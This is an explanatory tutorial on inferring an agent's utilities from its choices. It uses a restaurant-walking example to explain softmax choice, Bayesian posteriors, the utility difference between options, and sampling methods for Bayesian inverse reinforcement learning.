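# Inferring Preferences from Choices: Posteriors over Utilities and the Utility Difference

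## The restaurant problem and the model of choice

Preference inference is the task of working out what an agent values, and by how much, from the choices it makes. The agent may be a shopper, a commuter or a computer program. Economists estimate demand this way, and cognitive scientists use much the same mathematics to describe how people read one another's intentions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the everyday example of social networks, which select stories and advertisements for a person based on that person's past behaviour.

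In the Bayesian version of the task, the observer assigns a probability to every set of preferences that could explain the choices. To do this, the observer starts with a model of how preferences produce choices, then uses Bayes' rule to reason from the choices back to the preferences.

### Bob's walk

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, contains a small problem that shows how the parts of preference inference work together. StampyAI, a volunteer project that collects texts on AI safety, reproduces several of the book's chapters in a public dataset. In the problem, Bob leaves work and looks for somewhere to eat. He knows the streets and the restaurants, and he wants a good meal without too long a walk. He can choose between two branches of a donut chain (Donut South and Donut North), a noodle shop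 (Noodle) and a vegetarian salad bar (Veg). The streets form a grid, and Bob moves one square at a time. The shortest route from his starting point is 4 steps to Donut South, 5 to either Donut North or Noodle, and 7 to Veg.

A utility table lists one number for each outcome that Bob cares about. The book gives him Donut 1, Noodle 2, Veg 3, and a time cost of −0.1 for each step he walks. The two donut branches share an entry because they sell the same food. Utilities have no natural unit, so a utility of 3 for Veg means little by itself, but the time cost lets us convert differences in utility into walking distances. Veg exceeds Donut by 3 − 1 = 2, which at 0.1 per step is equivalent to 20 steps. If Bob stood at the door of a donut shop, he would still walk to a salad bar less than 20 steps away, and at exactly 20 steps he would be indifferent. Doubling every number in the table makes the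 difference 4 and the time cost 0.2 per step, which is still equivalent to 20 steps.

The best destination is the one with the highest meal value after subtracting the penalty for the walk. Veg comes to 3 − 0.7 = 2.3, Noodle to 1.5, Donut South to 0.6 and Donut North to 0.5, so a Bob who never makes mistakes goes to Veg for salad.

One exercise in the book is to change the table so that Bob goes to Donut South instead. Raising the value of a donut above 2.7 does this, and so does leaving the food values alone and raising the time cost above 1 per step, which makes Bob take the nearest meal. An observer would see the same four steps whether Bob loves donuts or hates walking, so the time cost should be treated as unknown, along with the food values.

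So far Bob has known what each walk will bring. When he doesn't, we replace utility with expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Veg sometimes closes early, and Bob goes home hungry if he finds it closed, which has a utility of 0. If the chance that Veg is open is one half, the walk there has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 − 0.7 = 0.8, compared with 1.5 for Noodle. Veg has the higher expected utility only if the chance that it is open exceeds about 73%.

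### Softmax choice and the noise parameter

Real people do not always pick the best option, and a model that assumed they did would break at the first slip. One walk to Donut North would have probability zero under Bob's table, and the observer would have to throw the table out for good. The usual remedy is softmax choice, in which the agent picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

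P(option) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the option)

The noise parameter α sets how reliably Bob picks the better option. At α = 0 he chooses at random, and as α grows without limit he becomes a perfect maximiser. If the walk counts as a single choice among four destinations, Bob's table gives these probabilities:

| Destination | Steps | Meal | Total utility | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
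| Donut South | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 25% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Donut North | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Noodle | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| Veg | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 25% | 56% | 91% |

The odds between any two options depend only on the gap between their utilities. Veg beats Donut South by 1.7, so at α = 1 Bob prefers it by exp(1.7), or about 5.5 to 1. The two donut branches differ by a single step, so the odds between them are only 1.1 to 1. A softmax agent is therefore less likely to make a mistake the more utility it would lose. The online book compares such an agent to a person who takes sloppy routes when little is at stake but is more careful when a lot is. The model describes carelessness reasonably well, but it describes habits poorly, such as smoking while trying to quit, where the same error recurs in the same direction. The book's later chapters replace the model for such cases.

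Bob does not really choose once, of course. He picks a direction at every corner, and the full model applies the softmax rule to each step. The expected utility of a step is what Bob gets immediately plus what he can expect from there onwards:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here s is the square Bob stands on, a is the direction he takes, s′ is the square where he arrives and a′ is his next move. Since a′ also comes from the softmax rule, Bob's plan accounts for his future mistakes. Noise in his choices makes heading north towards Veg worth slightly less to him, because he may enter Donut North by mistake on the way.

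The step-by-step version also lets the observer learn from both Bob's route and his destination. A first step left leads only to Donut South, while a first step north leaves the other three restaurants available. Donut North is easiest to reach after four steps up the street, when it is one step to Bob's left and Veg is still three steps away. If he walks on, he has turned down a donut worth 0.9, counting the remaining step, for a salad worth 2.7, counting the remaining three.

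### Running the model backwards

Everything up to here goes from a utility table to a choice. The observer has the choice and wants the table, and Bayes' rule makes the connection:

P(U | choices) ∝ P(choices | U) P(U)

U is a complete utility table. P(U) is the prior, the probability the observer gave that table before seeing Bob move. P(choices | U) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that table would have made Bob's choices, which the softmax model gives. The likelihood of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. P(U | choices) is the posterior, the probability of the table after seeing the choices. The sign ∝ means "proportional to." The observer multiplies prior by likelihood for every table, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

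Suppose α = 1 and there are two candidate tables: Bob's table from above, and one that reverses the food utilities (Donut 3, Noodle 2, Veg 1) but keeps the same time cost. Bob walks to Veg. That choice has a probability of 56% under the first table and 4% under the second, so it favours the first by about 13 to 1. An observer who initially considered the tables equally likely now gives the first a probability of 93%. An observer who initially gave it only 25%, perhaps because most of Bob's colleagues usually eat donuts, now gives it 81%. A second walk to Veg multiplies each observer's odds by 13 again, after which the two nearly agree.

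The strength of the evidence depends on what else Bob could have done. *Social cognition*, Jern's textbook chapter with worked code, illustrates this with two choices of fruit. Rue takes a peach, an apple and an orange rather than a banana. Jules takes a single peach rather than an apple, an orange and a banana. Both got a peach, but Jules gave up three fruits for it. If every fruit is worth 1, the softmax rule gives Rue's choice a probability of 0.881 and Jules's 0.119. If a peach is worth 4 instead, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.731. Rue's choice is only slightly more likely if she loves peaches, while Jules's is about six times as likely, so Jules's choice is much stronger evidence of a love of peaches.

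A choice can carry no information about preferences. In a chapter of the online textbook ProbMods, also titled *Social cognition*, Sally presses the same button on a vending machine three times. The presses are evidence that she likes cookies if her button mostly gives cookies and the other mostly gives bagels, but they leave her tastes as uncertain as before if both buttons mostly give cookies. Bob's long walk past a donut shop is informative for the same reason that Jules's peach is.

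The joint posterior gives a probability to each combination of a whole table and values for any other unknowns, such as α. The marginal posterior is the distribution of one quantity alone. The observer computes it by adding up the joint probabilities of all the combinations that agree on that quantity. For example, the probability that Veg is worth 3 is the sum of the probabilities of every table with a 3 in the Veg row.

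Summing the joint posterior into marginals loses information about how the utilities are related. Suppose only two tables remain possible, each with probability one half: Donut 1 and Veg 3, or Donut 5 and Veg 7. The marginals show Donut at 1 or 5 and Veg at 3 or 7, so a reader who saw only these would think it quite possible that Bob prefers donuts, with Donut at 5 and Veg at 3. The joint posterior rules that out because Veg is 2 higher than Donut in both tables.

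### Where the approach comes from

The choice rule is older than the rest of the model. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived a rule of this form in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived it from a random-utility model, in which the chooser makes no mistakes. Each option's utility has a part that the researcher can see and a part that only the chooser knows. If the hidden parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choice probabilities are exactly softmax from the researcher's point of view. Bob's walk to Donut North could therefore be a mistake, or he could, as in McFadden's model, have wanted a donut that day. Choice data of this kind cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the difference matters to anyone who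 plans to correct Bob's choices on his behalf.

Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness that appears in Bob's neighbourhood. If Donut North closes, we would expect its customers to go to Donut South, which sells the same food. The softmax rule instead divides them among all the remaining restaurants in proportion to their existing shares. At α = 1, most of Donut North's 9% of visits go to Veg, which rises from 56% to 61%, while Donut South gains about one percentage point. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and it is a good reason to be careful about what counts as a separate option.

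Computer scientists came to the problem through reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In 1998 Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000 and immediately faced the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

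Cognitive scientists call the same inversion inverse planning. In 2005 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, showed sixteen people animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse always passed through the same unmarked spot on its way. The viewers at first expected it to run straight to the cheese from a new starting place, but they grew more confident with each further run that it would make the detour. This pattern results when a prior favours simple goals and the likelihoods from successive runs gradually outweigh it.

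Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed the theory and tested it in three experiments with agents in mazes. Their agent loses a little utility with every move until it reaches its goal, much as Bob does, and picks its moves by a softmax rule. However, they infer the agent's goal rather than a utility table. A probability for each goal shows where Bob is likely heading, but not how many steps he would walk to eat there instead of somewhere else.

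Evans and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2016, inferring the utilities, α and the agent's possible biases from walks through a restaurant grid very like Bob's. The online book appeared the same year, according to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org* (2026), a page generated from the book's code repository. Readers can still run and edit the book's programs in a browser. The book's models are built by hand, and later work has tried to automate that step. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), a language model turns descriptions and images of a scene into a formal environment and a rational agent. The system then applies Bayesian inverse planning to them.

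### Ten thousand tables

The joint posterior is large even for Bob's small problem. His table has four entries: Donut, Noodle, Veg and the time cost. If the observer allows ten possible values for each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 candidate tables, and the posterior gives a probability for each one. Ten possible values of α raise the number to 100,000. A computer can easily handle a list that long, but nobody can read it, and a friend choosing a restaurant for Bob's birthday could not use it in that form. The four marginals would reduce the 10,000 numbers to 40, but they would hide how the entries vary together. The friend needs that information, because whether Bob would rather have salad or donuts depends on two entries at once.

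## Computing the posterior and reading off the utility difference

The friend who is choosing a restaurant for Bob's birthday needs one quantity from the joint posterior: how much more Bob likes salad than donuts. This is the utility difference Δ, the utility of Veg minus the utility of Donut. Every utility table contains both numbers, so every table has its own Δ. The observer computes the distribution of Δ in six steps:

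1. Choose a prior, which gives a probability to every candidate table.
2. For each table, compute the probability of each choice that Bob made.
3. Multiply the table's prior probability by all of those choice probabilities.
4. Divide every product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1. This is the joint posterior.
5. Compute Δ inside every table.
6. Add up the probabilities of the tables that share a value of Δ.

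The subtraction inside each table should come before the summary. Most software summarises each utility separately. Comparing those summaries gives the right mean for Δ, but it can give a badly wrong probability that Bob prefers salad.

### Sixteen tables and one choice

Suppose Noodle is closed and Bob stands equally far from a donut shop and the salad bar, so the effect of distance cancels out in the softmax rule. The observer thinks Veg and Donut could each be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, which gives 16 utility tables with a prior probability of 1/16 each. The noise parameter α is 1. Bob goes to Veg.

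With two options, the softmax rule reduces to

P(Veg) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

A table with Veg 3 and Donut 1 has a Δ of 2, so it gives Bob's choice a probability of 0.881. The reversed table, with Veg 1 and Donut 3, gives it 0.119. These two likelihoods add up to 1, as they do for each of the six pairs of reversed tables, and the four tied tables each have a likelihood of 0.5, so all 16 likelihoods add up to 8. The prior is the same for every table and cancels, so a table's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by 8. For Veg 3 and Donut 1, that is 0.881 / 8, or 11.0%.

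| | Donut 0 | Donut 1 | Donut 2 | Donut 3 | Marginal for Veg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veg 0 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Veg 1 | 9.1% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 20.2% |
| Veg 2 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 29.8% |
| Veg 3 | 11.9% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 38.3% |
| Marginal for Donut | 38.3% | 29.8% | 20.2% | 11.7% | 100% |

The mean utility is 1.95 for Veg and 1.05 for Donut. Before the choice, both were 1.5. All the tables with the same Δ lie on one diagonal, and adding up each diagonal gives the distribution of Δ:

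| Δ | Number of tables | Likelihood of choosing Veg | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.047 | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| −2 | 2 | 0.119 | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| −1 | 3 | 0.269 | 18.8% | 10.1% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.500 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.731 | 18.8% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 6.3% | 11.9% |

The probability that Veg is higher is now 0.61, up from 0.375. The probability of a tie is 0.25, and the probability that Donut is higher is 0.14. The mean of Δ is 0.89. (Subtracting the rounded means gives 0.90, but the unrounded ones are 1.947 and 1.053.)

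Bob's choice does not change the probability of a tie or of any size of gap. The probability of a gap of 2, counting both directions, was 25% before he chose and still is. With this prior, a single choice only moves probability from one direction to the other, so it is evidence about which food Bob prefers but not about how strongly he prefers it. A second visit to Veg is also evidence about strength. The observer multiplies by the likelihood again and rescales, and the probability that Veg is higher rises to 0.77, the probability of a tie falls to 0.19, and the mean of Δ rises to 1.35.

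The most probable single table is Veg 3 and Donut 0, with a Δ of 3. An observer who reported that table's Δ would have only a 12% chance of being right. The most probable value of Δ is 1, because three tables share it.

The same procedure works when the distances differ. From Bob's usual starting point, Veg is 7 steps away and the nearest donut shop is 4. If the time cost is known to be 0.1 per step, we replace Δ with Δ − 0.3 in the formula for the likelihood. One visit to Veg then gives a probability of 0.64 that Veg has the higher utility and a mean Δ of 0.98. Both are slightly higher than before because Bob walked three extra steps to reach Veg. If the observer doesn't know the time cost, it becomes one more entry in each table, and the list of tables gets longer.

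With many choices, the product in step 3 becomes too small for a computer to store. For example, an ordinary program that multiplies one half by itself 1,100 times returns zero. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities, subtract the largest total from every total, and convert back from logarithms at the end.

### Why two marginals cannot replace the joint posterior

Suppose the observer keeps only the two marginals from the first table and discards the 16 cells. To calculate the probability that Veg has the higher utility, the observer must then assume how the two utilities are related, and the usual assumption is that they are independent. Multiplying the marginals gives 0.62 for Veg higher, 0.21 for a tie and 0.17 for Donut higher. The correct values are 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. The errors are small because the correlation between the two utilities is only 0.19 after one choice.

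More data makes the error worse. Suppose Bob faces the same choice 100 times and goes to Veg 73 times, which is almost exactly the rate that a Δ of 1 produces. The posterior probability that Δ is 1 is then 99.98%, split equally among three utility tables. Written as (Veg, Donut), these are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). They stay equally probable however many choices the observer sees, because the softmax rule depends only on Δ.

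In the marginals, Veg is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and Donut is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Treating them as independent produces nine equally likely combinations. Veg is higher in six, the two are tied in two, and Donut is higher in one, so the probability that Bob prefers salad comes out as 2/3. But Veg is higher in all three remaining tables, so the true probability is 1.

The whole-number utilities make this example tidy, but the problem does not depend on them. Let the utilities V (for Veg) and D (for Donut) have independent normal priors with the same mean and a variance of 1. Suppose Bob's choices have given Δ a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. It helps to work with the sum S = V + D alongside the difference Δ = V − D. Under this prior, S and Δ are independent and each has a variance of 2. The choices provide evidence about Δ only, so the variance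 of S is still 2, while the variance of Δ has fallen to 0.2², or 0.04. Since V = (S + Δ)/2 and D = (S − Δ)/2,

Var(V) = Var(D) = (2 + 0.04)/4 = 0.51

Cov(V, D) = (2 − 0.04)/4 = 0.49

Each utility therefore has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the correlation between them is 0.49/0.51, or 0.96. The variance of the difference is

Var(Δ) = Var(V) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(V, D) = 0.51 + 0.51 − 0.98 = 0.04

which is where we started. An observer who assumes independence leaves out the covariance and gets a variance of 1.02, which makes the standard deviation of Δ about 1.01 instead of 0.2. The probability that Bob prefers salad then appears to be 0.84. In fact zero lies five standard deviations below the mean of Δ, and the chance that Bob prefers donuts is about 3 in 10 million.

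A chart of the two marginals would show two wide, overlapping bell curves with centres 1 apart. The overlap only shows doubt about where the pair of utilities sits on the scale, though most readers would take it as doubt about the preference. The marginals still give the correct mean of Δ in all of these examples, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means whatever the correlation is.

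### When there are too many tables to list

Enumeration is exact and is the best method for a problem as small as Bob's, but a menu of ten dishes with ten possible values each would need ten billion tables. For larger problems, the observer instead draws a random sample of tables, in which more probable tables appear more often. Carpenter (2023), in *Getting Started with Bayesian Statistics*, a tutorial for the modelling language Stan, describes each draw as a possible value for all of the unknowns at once. Each draw therefore contains values for Veg and Donut from the same table, and the observer can subtract them to compute Δ.

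Getting the draws is difficult because step 4 divides by a sum over every table, which nobody can compute if the list is too long to write down. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the sum by moving through the tables in a random walk. In the simplest version, the program holds one current table and picks a neighbouring table at random. It computes prior times likelihood for both, then divides the new table's value by the current table's. If this ratio is 1 or more, the program moves to the new table. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it doesn't move, it counts the current table again. The unknown sum would divide both values, so it cancels in the ratio.

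In the 16-table example, suppose the current table is Veg 2 and Donut 1, with a likelihood of 0.731. If the program proposes Veg 3 and Donut 1, whose likelihood is 0.881, it always moves. If it proposes Veg 1 and Donut 1, whose likelihood is 0.5, it moves 68% of the time. If it proposes a table outside the grid, it stays at the current table. In the long run, the share of time the program spends at each table equals that table's posterior probability.

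In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied this method to an agent that moves through an environment, as Bob does. They assigned an unknown reward to every state (in Bob's case, every square on the map) and used the softmax rule for the likelihood. They also discussed which prior to choose. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of the rewards. A prior concentrated near zero is better if most states have negligible rewards. For a problem with a goal, they suggested a distribution with peaks at the low and high ends, since most states are then worth little and a few are worth a lot. This last prior fits Bob's map well, because the map has four restaurants and many squares of plain street.

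Calculating the likelihood takes the most computation in their method. The value of each step depends on the steps after it, so the program has to solve Bob's whole planning problem, and solve it again for each new candidate table. A walk of 100,000 moves could mean solving it 100,000 times.

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces this computation by storing the best plan for the current table. When it proposes a small change to the rewards, it first checks whether the old plan is still best. If so, it can compute the new expected utilities with a linear formula. Otherwise it revises the old plan, which usually takes only a few rounds because the new plan tends to be similar. They also proved that, for a uniform prior over a suitably narrow range, the number of moves the walk needs grows at most roughly with the square of the number of states, though the proof does not limit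 the computation needed for each move.

In experiments on simulated agents, with environments of 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. For one environment with 16 states, they plotted the sampled rewards of two states against each other. The plot was very similar to one made from rewards that had actually produced the same behaviour. Such a plot shows the joint posterior of two utilities, and we can read off Δ at every point.

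*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies this work as the first in inverse reinforcement learning to use a softmax likelihood. The survey contrasts this work with maximum-entropy methods, which solve an optimisation problem with a unique solution and need no random walk. Those methods are faster and easier to scale, but they produce a single best-fitting reward function, which gives one value of Δ and no indication of its uncertainty.

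Sampling and enumeration can also work together. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, a short coding tutorial, has an agent choose between an Italian and a French restaurant, each of which may turn out bad, good or spectacular. The program enumerates the outcomes to find expected utilities of 3.2 for the Italian and 5.3 for the French. It then uses MCMC to infer α from 44 choices, 41 of them French. The best-fitting α is about 1.25, since exp(1.25 × 2.1) gives odds of roughly 14 to 1. The tutorial treats the utilities as known, but an observer who also had to infer them could have the walk change α along with the entries in the utility table. Each draw would then contain a whole table and a value of α.

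### Sampling values instead of utilities

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid planning during the walk. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes the expected utilities of the actions and works back to the utilities that would produce them. Working forwards requires a plan, but working backwards only takes a subtraction. Apart from a discount on later rewards, the formula is

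U(s, a) = EU(s, a) − E[EU of the best action at s′]

As before, s′ is the square that move a leads to from s.

Suppose Bob is on the street next to Donut North, with Veg three steps ahead. The program proposes that walking on is worth 2.7 to him, and that the best action at the next square is worth 2.8. The step must then have a utility of 2.7 − 2.8 = −0.1, which is the time cost. The program uses the proposed values in the softmax rule to compute the likelihood, and evaluates the prior at the utilities found by subtraction. The formula assumes that Bob will choose perfectly after this step, whereas in the online book's step-by-step model he allows for his own later mistakes.

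The calculation is simple enough for the program to work out which direction makes the posterior rise fastest. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses this slope to make long moves without having most of them rejected. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with PolicyWalk, and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on square grids of three sizes. They measured the seconds each method took to produce one effective draw, meaning as much information as one independent draw would provide:

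| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, PolicyWalk took about four minutes for each effective draw and ValueWalk took less than a second. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of 13 in this speedup, and sampling values instead of rewards accounts for another factor of 24. On the smallest grid, where samples from the two methods were compared, they did not differ significantly, so the extra speed did not reduce accuracy.

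ValueWalk is most useful when every state has its own unknown reward. Bob's table has only four entries, and all the street squares share one time cost. If the program proposed a separate value for every move on the map, the subtraction would usually give a different time cost for each street. Sampling the four entries and planning each time is simpler. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly used PolicyWalk for an environment with structured rewards and ValueWalk for one with a different random reward in every state.

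The smallest of the three grids also shows what the joint posterior can add to the marginals. In it, an expert walks to a final square worth 10 and avoids a hazard worth −30. After 50 observed steps, the marginal histogram for the final square's reward included both positive and mildly negative values. An expert might go there because the square is good, or because reaching it ends a walk through bad squares. Bajgar and colleagues plotted pairs of rewards and found that the final square was negative only when other squares were negative too, and that the hazard was worth less than the two squares below it in practically every posterior draw.

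### Faster approximations

ValueWalk is still slow on harder problems. For three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took between 2 and 19 hours. AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes. It uses variational inference instead of a random walk. The researcher chooses a simple family of distributions, often normal ones, and the program adjusts the mean and spread to find the member of that family closest to the posterior.

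AVRIL's speed is useful only if the fitted distribution has the right spread, and AVRIL's is too narrow. It considers just one set of expected utilities for the agent's actions, so it leaves out the uncertainty about them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix the spread while keeping the speed. Its method, QVIRL, fits a joint normal distribution to the expected utilities, then derives the rewards by subtraction, as ValueWalk does. The distribution explicitly includes covariances, which matter because adding the same constant to every option's value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The options' values therefore tend to be correlated in the posterior, as they were for Veg and Donut above.

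The methods were tested on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short walks observed on each. ValueWalk's draws served as the reference. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The last column gives the score of an agent that acts on the average inferred reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is perfect behaviour.

| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Expert's choice probability inside 90% interval | Score of the resulting agent |
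|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −22 |

QVIRL does nearly as well as the reference on all three measures. The choice probabilities are the more useful check for our purposes. Each reward interval concerns only one square, so a method could pass that test with the wrong covariances. Choice probabilities under the softmax rule depend on differences between values, which are closer to what we need for Δ. But these are differences between moves from the same square, and a difference between two restaurants could behave differently. The safest check is to compute Δ with both the fast method and MCMC on a version of the problem small enough for both.

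The shape of the fitted distribution can also be a problem. In the nine-square grid, the true joint posterior had sharp edges that no normal distribution can reproduce. In the test on 100 grids, among the agents designed to do well in the worst tenth of cases, QVIRL's scored 50 and ValueWalk's scored 62. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL is less accurate in the tails of the posterior. A small probability that Bob prefers donuts is a tail probability, so it is one of the estimates most likely to be inaccurate.

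Other recent methods save time by doing most of the computation in advance. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) simulates many sets of behaviour, computes the exact posterior for each, and trains a neural network to reproduce those posteriors. Each new posterior then takes a single pass through the network. For Bob, this would mean enumerating the tables for thousands of simulated walks once, and then getting an approximate posterior for any real walk almost immediately. *MAVRL* (2026) combines a network of this kind with variational inference to learn one reward function from several types of feedback.

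Another problem arises when the choices come from several people. Suppose half of Bob's office has a Δ of 2 and the other half has a Δ of −2. A single table fitted to all their lunches would have a Δ near 0, which describes none of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) sorts the demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward function, and also infers the number of groups. This MCMC method still has to plan for each draw, so it spreads the work over many processors. The observer would then compute Δ separately for each group.

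### Computing Δ from the draws and judging its error

However the observer gets the draws, they form a long table with one row per draw and one column per unknown. Δ is a new column, which the observer fills by subtracting Donut from Veg in each row:

| Draw | Veg | Donut | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean of the new column estimates the mean of Δ, which is 0.8 for these five rows. The fraction of positive entries estimates the probability that Veg is higher, here 3/5. The middle 90% of the column gives a 90% interval. The other columns, such as α or the time cost, can be ignored, which has the same effect as summing over them. The Veg and Donut values in each row must stay together, because sorting the two columns separately before subtracting, or taking Veg from one run and Donut from another, destroys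 their correlation.

Five draws are obviously too few. The usual measure of the error that comes from using a limited number of draws is the Monte Carlo standard error:

standard error of the mean = standard deviation of Δ / √(effective number of draws)

In the 16-table example, Δ has a standard deviation of 1.30 after one choice, so 400 effective draws estimate its mean to within about 0.07. To find the error in the estimated probability that Veg is higher, the observer writes 1 for each draw where it is and 0 otherwise, then applies the same formula to that column. That column's standard deviation is √(0.61 × 0.39), or 0.49, so the error is about 0.024. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take about 9,500 effective draws.

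The effective number of draws is usually smaller than the actual number, because each step of a random walk starts where the last one ended, so neighbouring draws resemble each other. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the effective number also differs between quantities within the same run. When Veg and Donut have a correlation of 0.96, the probable tables form a long, thin ridge. A walk with small steps moves along the ridge slowly but across it quickly. Such a run may contain few effective draws of Veg and many of Δ, so the observer should compute the effective number for the Δ column.

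Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four walks from different starting points and checking that they agree. To check this, they use an improved version of R-hat, a statistic that compares the spread of all the draws combined to the spread within each walk. If the walks have settled in different places, the combined spread is larger and R-hat is well above 1. They advise using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective number of draws is above 400.

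The more uncertain the posterior is, the less precise the estimate has to be. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, estimated how long influenza patients took to recover in an outbreak at a boarding school. With 4,000 draws, one run gave a median of 1.85 days and a 90% interval from 1.61 to 2.12. With 40 draws, a run gave 1.79 days and an interval from 1.45 to 2.18. The shorter run is rougher, but a nurse would plan for about two days in either case. As Margossian and Gelman explain, extra draws reduce only the sampling error, so they add very little once that error is small compared with the posterior standard deviation. If Δ has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2 and a sampling error of 0.02, the observer will learn more from watching Bob choose another lunch than from taking more draws.

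Some summaries, such as the ends of an interval, do need long runs because they depend on the few draws near the edges of the distribution. *bayesics* (2026), which describes a statistics package, shows that they need far more draws than the mean does for the same margin of error. For a normal posterior and independent draws, the end of a 90% interval needs about 4.5 times as many draws as the mean, and the end of a 95% interval about 7 times as many. The active-learning experiments from 2025 ran 100 warm-up steps, collected 200 draws and generally thinned them to 50. That may be enough to decide which demonstration to request next, but even if the 50 draws were independent, a probability like 0.61 would have a standard error of about 0.07.

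Very small probabilities need the most care. In the normal example, the chance that Bob prefers donuts was about 3 in 10 million, so a run of 4,000 draws would almost certainly contain none in which he does, and the program would print a probability of exactly 0. If the draws were independent, the observer could conclude from that count, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 3/4,000, or 0.075%.

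## Choosing the summary that fits the decision

Once the friend has the distribution of Δ, they still have to decide which number to take from it. Six summaries are common, and they can lead to different restaurant choices. We compare them on two examples. The first is the 16-table posterior after a single visit to Veg. In the second, Veg has started putting peanuts in every salad. The friend sees a 10% chance that peanuts make Bob ill, in which case Δ is −20. Otherwise, the friend thinks, Bob still likes Veg slightly more than donuts, and Δ is 1. Bob knows whether peanuts make him ill, but the friend hasn't seen him choose since the menu changed.

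| Summary | Question it answers | After one visit | With peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Δ | Which option should we pick for Bob? | 0.89 | −1.1 |
| Probability that Δ is above 0 | Which option does Bob probably prefer? | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Posterior predictive probability of Veg | What will Bob do next? | 66% | 66% |
| 90% interval for Δ | How much do we know? | −1 to 3 | −20 to 1 |
| Expected loss if we pick Veg / Donut | What does a mistake cost? | 0.18 / 1.07 | 2.0 / 0.9 |
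| Δ in the most probable table | Which single explanation fits best? | 3 | 1 |

Picking Veg instead of Donut changes Bob's utility by Δ, so the mean of Δ is the average effect of that pick. In the peanut example, the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the friend should book the donut shop even though Bob probably prefers salad. The probability that he prefers salad is higher in this example (0.90) than in the other one (0.61), where salad is the right pick. The probability that Δ is above 0 doesn't depend on how large Δ is, so it suits decisions in which every wrong answer is equally bad, such as a bet on which food Bob would call his favourite.

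The posterior predictive probability is the softmax probability of Veg, averaged over the distribution of Δ. If the two restaurants are equally far away and α is 1, the peanut example gives 0.9 × 0.731 plus almost nothing, or 66%. A cook deciding how many salads to prepare would use this probability. It is 66% in both examples, even though the friend should choose salad in one and donuts in the other. The order of the calculation matters here too, because putting the mean Δ of −1.1 into the softmax formula gives 25%.

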